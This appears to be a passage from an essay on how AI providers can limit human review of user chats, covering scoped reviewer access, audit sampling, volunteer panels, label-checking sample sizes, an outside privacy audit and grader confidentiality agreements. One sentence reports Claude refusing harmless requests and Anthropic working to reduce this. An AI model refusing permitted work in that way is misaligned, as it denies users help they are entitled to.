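Some conversations will still need a human reader, but a provider can limit what each reader can open. Christakis recommends just-in-time access, which gives a reviewer permission for a particular task and removes it afterwards. A safety reviewer investigating a flag on Claire's chat could open that chat for an hour, but could not search for a neighbour's name. Christakis also recommends logs that staff cannot alter and regular independent reviews of who has opened what. Outsiders can't tell how far providers already follow these recommendations.

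A log is of little use if nobody examines it. Suppose a reviewer opens ten chats in a year out of curiosity, and auditors check a random 1 percent of all accesses. The chance that they find at least one of the ten is

P = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent

A program that compared every access with the reviewer's assigned cases could catch all ten. It would need only the log, so the check wouldn't expose any more conversations.

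Christakis's proposal to notify users about review is harder to apply to grading than to safety checks, because once a provider has unlinked a chat from its account, it can't tell whose chat a grader has read. The provider could instead notify the user when it selects the chat, while it still knows the account, and wait a week before passing the text to a grader. The user could then reread the conversation and withdraw it. More people would refuse, but they would know what the conversation contained when they decided.

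Paid volunteers are another source of readable conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers told volunteers before they signed up that the study would collect their complete ChatGPT histories and that they could withdraw. Software removed names and contact details in each person's browser before the upload. Because the histories could still identify people, the researchers plan to let other academics see only part of the collection, under an agreement that forbids re-identification. The volunteers' relatives and colleagues also appear in the chats but had no say in how they were collected or shared.

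A provider can also use summaries to decide what to ask volunteers for. Willison quotes an Anthropic employee on how the company tried to stop Claude from refusing harmless requests. It used Clio to identify the subjects of those requests, then paid people to write new examples and generated artificial ones, without training on the users' conversations. More recently, Anthropic has interviewed volunteers about their use of AI and may combine their answers with aggregate summaries of how they use Claude. Interviews can explain why people were dissatisfied, which is hard to infer from a category label.

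### Which failures each method can find

| Method | Who sees the text | Failures it can find | Failures it misses | Must people check the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio-style summaries | Software; a few staff in safety cases | Common problems and patterns across accounts | Rare cases and subtle mistakes | Yes, especially labels for behaviour |
| Set categories, as in OpenAI's study | Software | Changes in known problems | Problems without a category | Yes, for each category |
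| Differentially private summaries | Software | Widespread problems in large collections | Problems affecting few conversations | Yes, and they must allow for the noise |
| Confidential computing | Software in protected hardware | What built-in checks detect or users report | New problems and patterns across accounts | Yes, using other conversations |
| Sealed Mode (proposed) | Software; staff in exceptional cases | Serious dangers that meet set criteria | Ordinary wrong answers | Yes, using volunteers' conversations |
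| Access granted per case | Authorised reviewers | Problems that software or users have flagged | Problems nobody has flagged | Reviewers check them as they read |
| Volunteer panels | Researchers or graders | Detailed mistakes in ordinary use | Problems among people who refuse | Reviewers can check them directly |

Checking labels requires far less reading than assigning them. If a program labels a share p of conversations correctly, the number n that people must check to measure p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, is about

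n = p(1 − p)(1.96/d)²

If a program labels conversations correctly 94 percent of the time, estimating its accuracy to within three percentage points requires people to check about 240 conversations, whether the program has labelled 250,000 or 250 million. Volunteers could easily supply that many. The provider would need a separate sample for each important label and language, and volunteers' chats may be easier to label than those of people who refuse to share. Even so, with a few thousand volunteered conversations, providers could probably answer many of the questions for which they now have contractors read other people's chats.

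A random sample of 240 would contain almost no examples of a rare danger, so checking labels for suicidal intent would still require safety reviewers to read conversations from people who haven't volunteered.

### Outside audits and secrecy agreements

Anthropic commissioned an outside test before it published the results of the three studies in August 2026. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the descriptions. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

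The result is reassuring about those descriptions, each of which Anthropic's staff had already checked. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers the kind of attack they have in mind possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. The test also didn't cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool or its general handling of user data, so it couldn't show how employees treat the conversations they are allowed to read.

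Auditors of human review could compare access logs with assigned cases, count how often masking fails to remove names, and interview graders without a manager present. They would need to read very few chats. European data protection authorities can already demand this kind of information, and a provider's confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from getting it.

Those agreements protect users, who don't want graders to repeat what they have read. But a grader who may not discuss the work at all also can't reveal that the company shows contractors unmasked names or has no procedure for handling a recording of an assault. The public learned of the practices at Amazon, Apple and Meta mainly from workers who spoke to journalists, and of Project Lily from leaked documents. Google treated the Belgian leak as a breach of its security rules, although customers learned something from it that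 Google's terms had not disclosed.

A better confidentiality agreement would forbid graders to disclose users' conversations but let them describe their working methods and report violations. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive already protects workers, including contractors' staff, who report breaches of data-protection law to the authorities. This protection does little good if nobody acts on the report, and according to Latombe, nobody did when Thomas Le Bonniec approached regulators about Siri.
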